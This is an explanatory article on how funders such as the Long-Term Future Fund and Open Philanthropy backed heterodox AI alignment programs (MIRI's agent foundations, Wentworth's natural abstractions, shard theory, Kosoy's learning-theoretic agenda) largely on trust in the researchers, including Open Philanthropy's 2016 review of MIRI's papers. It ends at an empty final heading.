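# Heterodox alignment research programs funded on trust in their researchers

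## The research programs and what it means to fund them on trust

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, use a stricter definition, under which highly capable systems should "produce all and only the outcomes their creators want". Most people who work on the problem start with existing AI models. They adjust a model's behaviour with extra training, test it, and adjust it again. Arb Research, a consultancy that surveys technical AI safety every year, estimated in 2025 that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff did this work, and that most of the industry paid for it.

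A much smaller number of researchers think that alignment needs a theory of agents, concepts or values that nobody has yet, and they have spent years trying to write one. Their programs are heterodox in that they depart from the main line of training and testing existing models. Philanthropic funders paid for this work largely because they trusted the researchers, in some cases while doubting the projects. This raises the questions of whether a review of the projects on their merits would have rejected them, and how other people have judged the work since.

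### Why reviewers disagree about alignment research

Alignment research has no measure of success equivalent to patient survival in a cancer drug trial. The hardest case is a system more capable than people in general, and no one yet has such a system to test a proposed solution on. Experiments on current models count as evidence only if their results carry over to later models, and researchers disagree about whether they do.

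*Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note from the theoretical alignment research group Dovetail, describes the field using the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for one whose researchers share no set of concepts, theories and methods. According to *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field*, researchers also disagree about what the problem is. The field has therefore grown around particular researchers and organisations, each with its own research agenda, which sets out a group of problems and why solving them would help. A reviewer who doesn't accept that reason will see little point in working on the problems, however good the applicant's plan for solving them.

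*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often experts agree about safety research proposals, to provide a comparison for AI models' judgments. It collected experienced researchers' preferences within 92 pairs of proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the study used only the preferences they reported holding strongly. Even then, the estimated agreement was 77%, compared with 50% by chance. The discussion and filtering were meant to raise agreement, so an ordinary panel would probably agree less. The study also covered only empirical proposals. Proposals for new theories are harder to review, because reviewers have to decide whether a theorem would matter if someone proved it.

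Work of that kind is also easy to overlook. Arb Research tried to include early-stage and hard-to-explain research in its survey, but admits that it mostly captured work on problems "you can write a paper on already".

### Project review and trust-based funding

In project review, experts judge the proposed work, its importance and its chance of success, and the funder decides on that basis. Trust-based funders rely mainly on the researcher's track record, reasoning and references, even when the project itself doesn't convince them.

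Suppose a mathematician leaves a university post and asks for a year's salary to study where an agent ends and its environment begins. The four-page proposal includes no experiments. The applicant says that the right definitions do not exist yet and that the project is to find them.

Three machine learning professors review the application. One likes the question, but all three point out that the applicant cannot describe a finished result or name an existing system that anyone would build differently because of the research. They score the application below the funding cutoff.

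A trust-based funder reads the same four pages and is no more convinced than the professors. But the funder has also read two years of the applicant's notes. In one, the applicant found a mistake in a well-known argument, and in another, they withdrew a claim of their own after a reader produced a counterexample. Two researchers the funder respects also say that talking to the applicant changed what they work on. The funder awards the grant because of this evidence. If the applicant drops the question in the third month for a better one, the professors would say the project had failed, but the funder would hardly mind because the grant paid for the applicant's judgment about what to work on.

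Trusting researchers does not make up for the lack of a test of progress, though. Somebody had to judge that the earlier projects in their track record were good, and in a field without shared standards, that judgment is as open to dispute as the new proposal.

Most funding decisions combine judging the project with trusting the researcher. Review panels look at the applicant's publications, and trust-based funders read the proposal, if only to see how the applicant thinks. Many funders also form an inside view, meaning their own judgment of the argument for a project, without relying on track record or other people's opinions. Trust can change that view. If a funder thinks an idea has a small chance of working, and learns that a careful researcher with a good record gives it a large chance, the funder has some reason to raise their estimate. Their rating of the project then partly reflects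 trust in the researcher, so it is hard to say afterwards whether the project or the trust decided the grant.

### Four programs

Agent foundations is mathematical work on what it means for a system embedded in the world to reason, decide and trust its own reasoning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, led this work and set it out as a formal agenda in the mid-2010s, calling its core "highly reliable agent design". Textbook models assume that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and interacts with its surroundings only through fixed inputs and outputs, as a chess program does. A real AI system is a physical part of the world it reasons about, has limited time to think, and may meet copies of itself or build a successor. MIRI's researchers looked for places where the textbook models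 fail under these conditions and tried to repair the mathematics. They assumed that people cannot reliably align a system whose reasoning they do not understand in principle, just as they could not have sent a rocket to the Moon without calculus. The program is heterodox because none of this work requires a working AI model.

Its supporters have not agreed on how the work would help, and Rice and Manheim separate four accounts. The most modest is that it improves understanding of some topics that bear on safety. A stronger one, "deconfusion", is that researchers have to clear up basic ideas about agency before they can align anything, even if no exact theory comes out of it. Other supporters hope for a theory exact enough to build at least one aligned system from the ground up. The most ambitious hope is for a theory that predicts how any AI system will behave, including one that its own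 developers cannot interpret. A reviewer who judges the work by this last aim could reject work that succeeds as deconfusion. Rice and Manheim add that no academic discipline the work touches has embraced or fully evaluated it. MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team in 2024.

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, began working on natural abstractions around the start of 2020 and announced the work as a project in 2021. A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that many different minds would arrive at because of how the world is structured. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth divides the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims: that such summaries exist, that they are mostly the ones people already use, and that they consist of information that stays relevant far from its source. For example, the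 position of one molecule in a gas makes no lasting difference on the other side of the room, but anyone can find the temperature of a gas at equilibrium by measuring any part of it. As everyday evidence, Wentworth cites a baby learning the word "apple" from one or two examples, which would be impossible if the baby had to consider every way of sorting images into apples and everything else. If the hypothesis is right, researchers should be able to look inside a neural network and find concepts they recognise. They could then describe human values in terms of trees and windows, without mentioning quantum fields. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) make this hope more precise by asking when an agent can be sure of translating its concepts into those of another agent that makes the same predictions using different concepts.

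Wentworth draws on sources that are unusual even among theorists, including financial markets and bacteria that swim towards sugar. Nobody can extract free money from an ideal market, and theorists had expected any such system to behave like a single agent maximising one measure of value. Ideal markets do not behave that way, because the prices at which traders will deal depend on how earlier trades spread the wealth among them. Wentworth told AXRP that a mismatch like this is a strong hint that the mathematics of ideal agents needs correcting.

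In 2022, Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, proposed shard theory. It holds that training gives an agent many context-dependent motivations, called shards, rather than a single goal equal to its reward. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) illustrates the idea with friendship. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre activates, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a friendship shard, which influences decisions in similar situations. Pope and Turner assume that reinforcement learning works in broadly the same way in brains and in artificial systems. The theory is heterodox because it starts from human psychology and does not treat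 an advanced AI as the maximiser of one goal, as alignment theory usually does. Its method is the closest of the four programs' to mainstream alignment research. *Shard Theory*, an overview written in a training program, lists predictions about reinforcement-learning systems that researchers can test by training such systems.

Vanessa Kosoy first described the learning-theoretic agenda in 2018. Its goal is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, built from statistical and computational learning theory, the branches of mathematics that deal with how much data and computing time a learner needs. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a candidate theory of its surroundings, gives simpler programs more weight, updates on what it observes, and chooses the actions with the highest expected payoff. No computer could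 run AIXI. It also can value only its own observations, whereas a person can care how many people have malaria without ever seeing them. Kosoy is trying to fix these and several other faults.

Kosoy (2023) argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that experiments alone are not enough, because without a theory nobody can be confident that results will extend to larger systems or new designs. The model is cryptography, where a proof that a protocol is secure reduces the question of security to whether the proof's assumptions hold, though it can't stop people from using their birthday as a password. Kosoy also maintains that every fundamental question about agency matters for alignment. An AI that lacks the ability a question concerns would probably be too weak to protect anyone, and an AI that has it for reasons no one understands would probably be misaligned. Anyone who accepts this argument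 has a reason to work on all of the agenda's problems, but it gives a project reviewer very little help in deciding which to fund first. The agenda uses standard tools from academic computer science and is heterodox in putting theory so far ahead of any particular system.

These are small programs whose researchers know one another. Arb Research's 2025 survey lists five names under the entry that includes Wentworth and three under Kosoy's, though the lists are not full headcounts. Wentworth supervised the team that produced the shard theory overview, and he and Abram Demski of MIRI both read a draft of Kosoy's 2023 account. A funder who asks for references on one program is therefore likely to hear from people in another. They will be well informed, but they tend to share the belief that alignment needs new theory, which an outside reviewer would want to question.

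### The funders

Open Philanthropy, later renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety in this period. Its staff counted MIRI researchers' confidence in their work as a point in its favour, even when the staff doubted the work themselves. At the donor-supported Long-Term Future Fund, a small group of managers makes many grants to individual researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Individual donors also gave directly to MIRI, which both did research and funded it. *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* describes Kosoy as an independent researcher supported by MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund.

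### Four ways to judge the output

Verdicts on these programs often seem to conflict when they are answers to different questions. It helps to keep four standards apart.

A paper is correct if its proofs hold and its experiments support its conclusions. A mathematician can check a proof without having an opinion about AI.

A result is novel if no one has already found it, perhaps under another name in statistics or economics. Judging novelty takes broad knowledge of neighbouring fields, and researchers who work outside universities can easily miss an earlier version of their own idea.

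A result is useful for alignment if it would help people make a real system do what they intend. This depends on what advanced AI systems turn out to be like, so two experts can agree on every line of a proof and still disagree about whether the result is useful. In their review *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) wrote out formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results and also criticised the agenda's relevance to alignment.

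Side benefits are what a program produces apart from its results, such as trained people or methods that others adopt. A program can produce them even if it fails at its main aim. They are easy to overrate without considering whether another program might have trained the same people for the same money.

Journal and conference referees mostly judge whether work is correct and novel, while a funder of alignment research is paying for work that is useful. Acceptance by a good journal is therefore strong evidence that a theorem is correct and new, but much weaker evidence that the grant behind it was worthwhile.

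## What grant records say about why the researchers were funded

The Long-Term Future Fund publishes a report on each grant round, and in many entries the manager who evaluated the grant explains the decision in the first person. These explanations are unusually frank, so they can help show whether the fund funded these researchers because it trusted them or because it liked their projects.

The managers give four kinds of reasons: the merit of the project, the researcher's track record, references from people who know the work, and, in a few cases, the value of having someone pursue an idea that most of the field neglects or doubts. Most write-ups mix several of these, so the most informative passages are those where a manager says what they would have done without one of them.

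### John Wentworth

Wentworth's first grant, in November 2019, was $30,000 to build a theory of abstraction. Habryka (2019), one of the fund's managers, gave a two-sentence explanation, which said that Wentworth had attended a MIRI summer program and proposed research directions that excited people there. It also said that several alignment researchers had sent strong testimonials, and that leading researchers had commented favourably on Wentworth's posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Habryka gave no opinion of the theory itself. Daniel Demski, who received $30,000 in the same round for independent work on agent foundations, had also attended MIRI's summer programs and had testimonials from people at MIRI.

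In 2021 the fund gave Wentworth another $35,000, this time to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one gave a lower score, and one did not score it. The scores do not separate the managers' opinions of the project from their opinions of Wentworth. The only public reasons are those of Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher who was serving as a guest manager.

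Hubinger also liked the project itself, for reasons that did not depend on who would do it. Wentworth had argued in the post "Alignment By Default" that a trained model might turn out to be aligned without special effort if the natural abstraction hypothesis holds. Hubinger did not expect the new work to settle that question, but he thought that understanding abstractions better would help researchers see how models work internally.

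But Hubinger added that the grant did not depend on it. He said that Wentworth had done good work before, and that researchers who have shown they can do it should have "a sort of tenure", so that they feel comfortable working on what excites them even if it does not excite others. Hubinger also mentioned that Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, both of MIRI, were very positive about Wentworth's work.

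The comparison with tenure is loose. Universities usually grant tenure after years of publication and letters from across a discipline. Wentworth's funding rested largely on forum posts that Hubinger had read and admired, and it lasted only until the next application. Hubinger also liked the project itself, which made the principle easy to state in this case.

In the same round, David Reber received a $3,273 grant to build a demonstration of a cautious AI agent that another researcher, Michael Cohen, had helped design. Hubinger suspected that the design's guarantees would not hold in deep learning, but recommended the grant anyway. One reason was that Cohen's record had earned him the same kind of tenure, which Hubinger extended to Reber because the two would work together. Hubinger also acknowledged applying a slightly lower standard because the grant was small.

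Later that year Wentworth received $50,000 for six months of general research, with no specific project to judge. In the report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, Hubinger justified the grant by saying that Wentworth was experienced enough to be trusted with open-ended work. A private funder paid because the managers thought such work might stray outside what a charity could support. In the same round, Aysajan Eziz received $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth. Habryka had little information about Eziz but approved the grant because more people would be working with Wentworth.

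In September 2022 the fund awarded Wentworth $180,000 for a year's work on applications of natural abstraction, bringing the total of his four grants to $295,000. This grant was by far the largest of the four, but *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists it in a single line of a table and gives no reasons for it.

### Vanessa Kosoy

The Long-Term Future Fund gave Kosoy $100,000 in 2020 to work on the learning-theoretic agenda. Habryka wrote in the fund's *November 2020* (2020) report that there had been no opportunity to fully understand the agenda, so the decision relied mainly on references from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a few independent researchers. Almost all of the referees thought the agenda was worth pursuing, though not all thought it was the most promising in the field. Habryka also knew some of Kosoy's other research and admired Kosoy's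 detailed critiques of other people's work.

Habryka was more excited about this grant than about any other in the round, and wrote that the research seemed to strike "right at the heart of the core problems". His praise for the project depends mostly on the references, because someone who has not fully understood an agenda can hardly judge independently how central it is.

The second grant, another $100,000 in April 2023, covered half of Kosoy's stipend for two years, and MIRI paid the other half. Habryka had still engaged relatively little with the central agenda and, as Bergal and colleagues report, had not found anyone who could explain it fairly straightforwardly. Habryka guessed that the work would expose mistaken assumptions about machine intelligence and so help researchers choose between approaches to alignment, but did not put much trust in this guess because it relied so heavily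 on other people's opinions.

More than two years after the first grant, Kosoy had published more work, but the manager responsible for the funding was hardly better able to assess it. This case therefore does not fit the defense funders sometimes give for relying on trust, which is that it lets them support a researcher until there are results to look at.

### Alex Turner and shard theory

Turner's first grant from the fund, $30,000 in 2019, came before shard theory. It was for work on impact measures, which define how much an AI agent changes its surroundings so that designers can limit the change. Habryka thought the work was very unlikely to produce much progress on the core problems, and had talked to other researchers who agreed.

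Habryka wanted to support Turner's way of working. Turner had studied a large number of mathematics textbooks, asked for public feedback early, and started on important subproblems without waiting to master all the background. Some researchers whose judgment Habryka trusted were also excited about impact measures. Without their endorsement, Habryka would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none, for fear of drawing attention away from better approaches. Endorsements were therefore close to necessary for Turner's grant, whereas Hubinger considered Wentworth's track record sufficient by itself.

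Turner received another $30,000 in 2020, which the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) report lists among the grants made outside the normal schedule. Habryka was happy with the quality of Turner's work and had become somewhat less sceptical of the approach. He also counted variety in Turner's favour, reasoning that a promising idea that many people doubt can be a better investment than one already known to be good, because others are less likely to pursue it. The fund made a third grant of $30,000 in 2021 on much the same grounds, with little further investigation, and in 2022 it added $31,500 to Turner's stipend at CHAI.

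In March 2023 the fund awarded $115,411 to Turner and a team for research on controlling a model's behaviour by changing its internal activity. In April it approved $220,000 for Turner to spend a year studying shard theory and the inner workings of reinforcement-learning systems. Habryka strongly disagreed with the direction of most of Turner's alignment research and was not especially excited about shard theory, but thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years.

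Habryka explained that Turner did high-quality work in directions Habryka would not have chosen, and had found more of interest there than Habryka expected. Habryka especially wanted to reward work that showed a funder to be partly wrong. This is the clearest case in the records of a manager funding research against their own inside view, although the project also had some appeal on its merits. Habryka considered the team's recent experiments an obvious thing to try and wanted to see much more work like them.

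The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which the same grantmaking team runs, gives a shorter public case for the $220,000. The fund cites Turner's past results and mentoring of other researchers, and justifies the high stipend partly by what Turner could earn in the private sector, which explains the size of the grant better than the decision to make it. Habryka usually started from industry pay minus 30%, and thought self-employed people needed 20–40% more than employees to cover costs such as health insurance. The shorter version leaves out Habryka's disagreement with the research, so anyone who read only that page would think this was an ordinary grant to a successful researcher.

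Two smaller grants supported other people working on shard theory. Logan Smith received $40,000 in September 2022 to spend six months studying how rewards shape an agent's inner values. In October, David Udell received $100,000 for a year with Turner's group, Team Shard. Including the two grants to Turner and the team, the fund committed $475,411 to this research in about eight months. The entries for Smith and Udell describe the work but not the fund's reasons for choosing them.

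### MIRI and its individual donors

The fund also supported MIRI as an organisation, with $50,000 in 2019 and $100,000 in 2020. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* report, Habryka began with the merit of the research, comparing its aim to the basic theory that Turing and Shannon created. MIRI seemed to be making real progress, though Habryka was unsure how fast. The main example was an algorithm that assigns reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Habryka found the result surprising but did not know whether it would be useful.

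Much of the remaining argument was about character. MIRI's core staff had worked on alignment when it offered little money or status, which Habryka took as a sign of integrity. Habryka concluded that they would often be right even when their choices looked strange, and that this was a reason to fund projects on which Habryka had no inside view. That goes further than Hubinger's tenure, which rested on research Hubinger had read and could judge.

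Helen Toner, who wrote the case for the 2020 grant, was more cautious. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) report describes MIRI as hard to evaluate because its research did not fit neatly into an existing discipline, the case for it depended on guesses about how AI would develop, and MIRI kept much of its work secret. Toner relied on the team's track record, some recent hires, and the acceptance of a MIRI paper by *The Journal of Philosophy*. In their write-ups on the four programs, the managers cite no judges from outside alignment research except the journal's referees.

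Individual donors could support MIRI without a panel and without publishing their reasons. Habryka named three of the best-known donors but did not say how much they gave: Jaan Tallinn, the investor Peter Thiel, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Habryka trusted the judgment of Tallinn and various smaller donors. He found Thiel's and Buterin's views interesting but did not necessarily trust them.

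Their support, along with that of institutions such as Open Philanthropy, then became one of Habryka's reasons for supporting MIRI. This makes it hard to tell how many people had examined the research for themselves. If every funder counts the others' support as evidence, many funders can be relying on very few independent judgments. Open Philanthropy's own 2020 grant to MIRI was far larger, at $6,243,750, and its committee set the amount by combining members' judgments, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*.

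### How the reasons compare

For each grant with a published explanation, the table sorts the reasons by kind. A dash means the manager gave no reason of that kind.

| Grant | Merit of the project | Track record | References | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth, 2019, $30,000 | – | Forum posts | Main reason | – |
| Wentworth, 2021, $35,000 | Strong | Enough by itself | MIRI researchers | – |
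| Wentworth, late 2021, $50,000 | No specific project | Main reason | – | – |
| Kosoy, 2020, $100,000 | Praised but not fully understood | Other research and critiques | Main reason | – |
| Kosoy, 2023, $100,000 | A tentative guess | Online contributions | Main reason | – |
| Turner, 2019, $30,000 | Doubted | Way of working | Close to necessary | – |
| Turner, 2020 and 2021, $30,000 each | Doubted, but less | Quality of work | Positive | In favour |
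| Turner, 2023, $220,000 | Mostly doubted | Main reason | – | In favour |
| MIRI, 2019, $50,000 | Favourable but uncertain | Strong | Other backers | – |
| MIRI, 2020, $100,000 | Hard to evaluate | Main reason | A journal's referees | – |

The managers made most of these grants because they trusted the researchers. They made a substantial case for the project itself only for Wentworth's 2021 grant and MIRI's 2019 grant, and Hubinger would have approved Wentworth's grant without that case.

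Whether the other projects would have passed a review of the research alone depends very much on who the reviewers were. If Habryka had judged only the proposed research, Turner would probably have received nothing in 2019, and Kosoy's proposal would have been almost impossible to score. But a panel of Kosoy's referees would have approved the proposal, because almost all of them thought the project itself deserved funding.

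### The same small circle

The main objection to these references is that they came from the same small circle as the applicants. Hubinger listed three admirers of Wentworth's work, including himself, and all three were MIRI researchers. MIRI's researchers also vouched for Kosoy, whose stipend MIRI later helped pay. Habryka worked on LessWrong, a discussion site that the 2019 write-up lists among MIRI's past projects.

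Grantees then became referees. In 2023 the fund gave $167,480 to a team that wanted to detect dishonesty in AI systems. Thomas Larsen, the manager responsible, noted that none of its members had an established research record and doubted that their direction would contribute much to a full solution. Strong references from Wentworth and another researcher, Colin Burns, made him a lot more excited about the project. The fund also supported some people who have examined these programs critically. In 2021 it gave $80,000 to a group that included Rice and Manheim, who later reviewed the arguments for highly reliable agent design.

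The referees may have been honest, but if their shared belief that alignment needs new theory is wrong, five enthusiastic references from MIRI are little better evidence than one.

Rules on conflicts of interest do not solve this problem, because they cover friendships and working relationships, and two researchers who have never met can still share the same assumptions. Some donors asked about such conflicts in a 2020 survey, and the Long-Term Future Fund planned stricter rules on grants to managers' personal acquaintances. Managers also stayed out of some decisions, as Hubinger did when a regular collaborator applied.

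The managers said that few other people could judge the work. Hubinger considered MIRI's researchers a good group to ask about agent foundations, and Toner pointed out that MIRI's research didn't fit naturally into an existing discipline. Habryka also distrusted ordinary peer review. Several authors had told him that they had to remove some of their most important contributions to alignment before their papers could be published.

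This is a reasonable argument against a panel of machine learning professors with no interest in alignment, but it does not explain why the managers could not consult alignment researchers who doubted the need for new theory. For Turner's first grant, Habryka talked to sceptics as well as supporters and described both views. The fund also asked outsiders, including Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI in 2021, to check some anonymous grants. The write-ups for Wentworth and Kosoy do not mention a similar check or a referee who opposed the grant.

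### What the records leave out

The fund showed its reports to grantees before publishing them, and managers thought carefully about what to include. If publicity was a problem, they could make an anonymous grant or refer the applicant to a private donor who did not publish reports. Public reports later became optional. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees, who together received $1.41 million, asked the fund not to publish a report on their grant. The fund paid out 327 grants in that period, and its report on the period gives longer explanations for only about 15.

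These practices probably make the published reasons more favorable to the projects than the managers' private views were. A manager has little reason to invent doubts about a grantee who will read them, so Habryka's criticisms of Turner's research are good evidence that he really had those doubts. A write-up without criticism is weaker evidence that the manager had no doubts.

A bigger gap is that the reports do not describe rejected applications, so nobody outside the fund can tell how often it rejected a good project because the applicant had no supporters. Bergal and colleagues put the acceptance rate for 2022 and early 2023 at 50%, or 37.4% when applications that managers turned down without a full evaluation are included. The fund did support at least one applicant whom none of the managers knew well. Marc Carauleanu received $2,491 in 2021, largely because Hubinger found the project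 exciting. But a 2019 applicant whose research Habryka doubted, as he doubted Turner's, and who had no endorsements from people Habryka trusted might well have received nothing and would not appear in any report.

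## Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's research

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI is the most thorough project review that any of the four programs has received, and many of the individual reviews are public. The Long-Term Future Fund mostly asked people close to MIRI for opinions on its kind of research, while Open Philanthropy also asked computer scientists who were not close to MIRI.

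Karnofsky, who was Open Philanthropy's executive director in 2016 and one of the three staff members behind its decision on MIRI, had criticised MIRI before. As co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, he had explained why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called (Karnofsky, 2012). He thought that an all-powerful AI would very probably bring disaster even if experts had checked the theory behind its goals. He also thought that the institute overlooked safer AI tools that only advise people, and that its theory would most likely prove irrelevant. He doubted the institute's competence too, partly because of a theft of $118,803 in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080.

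### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and reviewed five, all from its work on highly reliable agent design. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. Nobody knows the 10^100th decimal digit of pi, so a probability of about 10% for each possible digit seems reasonable. But standard probability theory requires 100% for the true digit and 0% for the others, because the definition of pi already determines the digit.

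One of the four papers, on "inductive coherence", gave an algorithm whose probabilities respect logical relations between statements. If two statements cannot both be true, for example, their probabilities add up to at most 1. Another was about learning from patterns when the answers arrive late, as they do when a computation takes a long time. For example, a reasoner that has seen many digits of pi should consider a distant digit as likely to be 5 as 3. The third was an unfinished draft by Kosoy on "optimal predictors", written three years before Kosoy first described the learning-theoretic agenda. The fourth, which MIRI had not yet written up, was logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before they are proved.

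The fifth result, a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, dealt with programs that must check a new version of themselves before installing it. Kurt Gödel proved that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so a program cannot prove that everything an equally strong successor proves will be true. Fallenstein and Kumar got around this by assuming, as set theorists sometimes do, that certain enormous sets called inaccessible cardinals exist. A system that assumes n + 1 of them can conclude that any statement provable by assuming n of them is true. Each program can therefore trust a successor that assumes one fewer, and the chain can continue for as many generations as the first program has assumptions. Fallenstein and Kumar built this in HOL, an existing logic for computer-checked proofs.

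Technical advisors Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student, though it found only one outsider with the right background for the theorem-proving paper. MIRI was still keeping logical induction confidential, so only Christiano and Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, Daniel Dewey, reviewed it, after hearing a presentation.

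The outside reviewers and the advisors answered different questions. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reprints the email in which Nick Beckstead, the lead investigator, explained the plan to MIRI. The outside reviewers were to judge whether the arguments were sound, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved understanding of reasoning with limited time. Beckstead left questions about AI risk, including the work's usefulness for alignment, to the advisors. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, especially why it might matter for safety. The staff and advisors then met for a day to compare their impressions.

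### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy summarised the reviewers' overall view of the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisors compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and added that a supervised student would get substantially more done in that time.

The theorem-proving paper was the exception. The paper's outside reviewer estimated in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer called the results an important milestone, but noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program. One advisor thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but was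 still "really unexcited about this as safety research". This advisor expected future AI systems to rely mainly on rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helped, so obstacles to proving theorems would have little effect on them.

Neither outside reviewer of the inductive coherence paper was impressed. One thought the theorems seemed correct but saw no reason to want these particular properties. The guarantees apply to the probabilities the algorithm eventually reaches, and someone who has to decide soon cannot tell how far the current probability is from the final one. The algorithm is also extremely slow. The other reviewer wanted natural examples in which it gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not. An advisor made a similar point about safety, saying that a system could meet the definition and still assign certainty to things it had not proved, as long as it eventually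 corrected itself.

The paper on delayed answers did worst. One outside reviewer found gaps in the proof of the main theorem and suspected that the authors could repair them with considerable effort. This reviewer thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, while the other thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could reproduce them in a day or two. The estimates are clearly rough, since they differ so much, but neither suggests that the result was difficult.

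Soares, who was MIRI's executive director, agreed with much of this. He accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. But he had a good answer to the complaint that the paper should have considered a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters who have been right in the past. The paper already contained an example where that method fails. A single fair coin decides a long run of outcomes, and the learner sees none of them until the run is over. If the coin came up heads, a forecaster who always predicts heads has been right many times in a row, so the standard method then predicts heads very confidently, although the next coin is also fair.

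Soares did not claim that either of the two weaker papers was important by itself. MIRI was interested in the apparent incompatibility between the simplest way to respect logic and the simplest way to learn from patterns. Attempts to combine the two approaches had led to logical induction, which no outside reviewer had seen.

The advisors had stronger doubts about the agenda's usefulness than about the papers. They generally did not think that solving its problems was crucial for reducing risk, though some thought it could help. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Soares attributed the disagreement to different views on how hard it is to align an AI system without understanding the principles of its reasoning, and on whether basic research can change which kind of AI comes first. Deep learning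 has dominated AI since then, and MIRI's research has not redirected the field. To be useful now, the research would have to apply to the kind of system that MIRI's researchers hoped to replace.

### Why Open Philanthropy still gave money

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It instead gave $500,000 for one year, mainly because it had reservations about the research. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016) dates the grant to August 2016. The staff thought any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible. They chose $500,000 to signal that they saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it enough to meet all its needs.

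The table lists their reasons for giving anything at all.

| Reason for the grant | Did it concern the research? |
|---|---|
| The assessment could be wrong, and few people are clearly qualified to make one | Yes |
| Traditional funders were less likely to support this research | Yes |
| MIRI's pessimism about standard methods added variety to the field | Partly |
| MIRI's new machine-learning agenda might produce better results | Yes, but other research than the papers under review |
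| More technical people would work on AI risk | No |
| MIRI had described the alignment problem early and in detail | No |
| MIRI had helped other researchers and organisations get started | No |
| MIRI shared Open Philanthropy's values | No |
| MIRI worked specifically on AI risk and could use more money | No |
| Senior staff had given a lot of time to the review | No |
| Open Philanthropy expected to ask for more of their time | No |

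Seven of the eleven reasons were unrelated to the quality of the research. Some of these were about rewarding past work. The advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some money for its early writing on the alignment problem, whatever they thought of its later mathematics. Conversations with MIRI had also helped persuade Open Philanthropy to work on AI risk.

The first reason comes closest to trust-based funding. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did, so the staff gave some weight to the possibility that MIRI knew better. They also noticed that Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about the work. Other considerations counted against MIRI but also had little to do with its theorems. The staff believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI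 researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem.

### Soares's predictions

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict their results. Soares gave probabilities that the outside reviewers would find each paper "bad", "meh" or "good", and warned that these numbers were not carefully considered.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | 25% | 65% | 10% | One reviewer, impressed |
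| Inductive coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two reviewers, neither impressed |
| Delayed answers | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two reviewers, both very critical |
| Optimal predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |

Announcing the grant, MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and mostly in line with Soares's predictions. That is a fair account of the reviewers' reasons. Soares expected them to say that the mathematics was correct but perhaps not hard, and that they did not quite see what problem it solved. He also foresaw the complaint that the paper on delayed answers ignored standard simplifications. But he said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone found serious technical flaws, and one reviewer of that paper reported important problems in its main proof.

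Soares's probabilities were less accurate. Nobody scored the reviews on his scale, but "good", "meh" and "bad" is a reasonable reading of the first three rows. He gave those verdicts 10%, 60% and 35%, which multiply to about 2%. Giving each verdict a one-in-three chance would have produced almost 4%. Three papers are far too few to judge his forecasting, and the largest miss was in MIRI's favour, but the record does not suggest that MIRI could predict its reviewers' verdicts with much precision.

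### When a bad review says little

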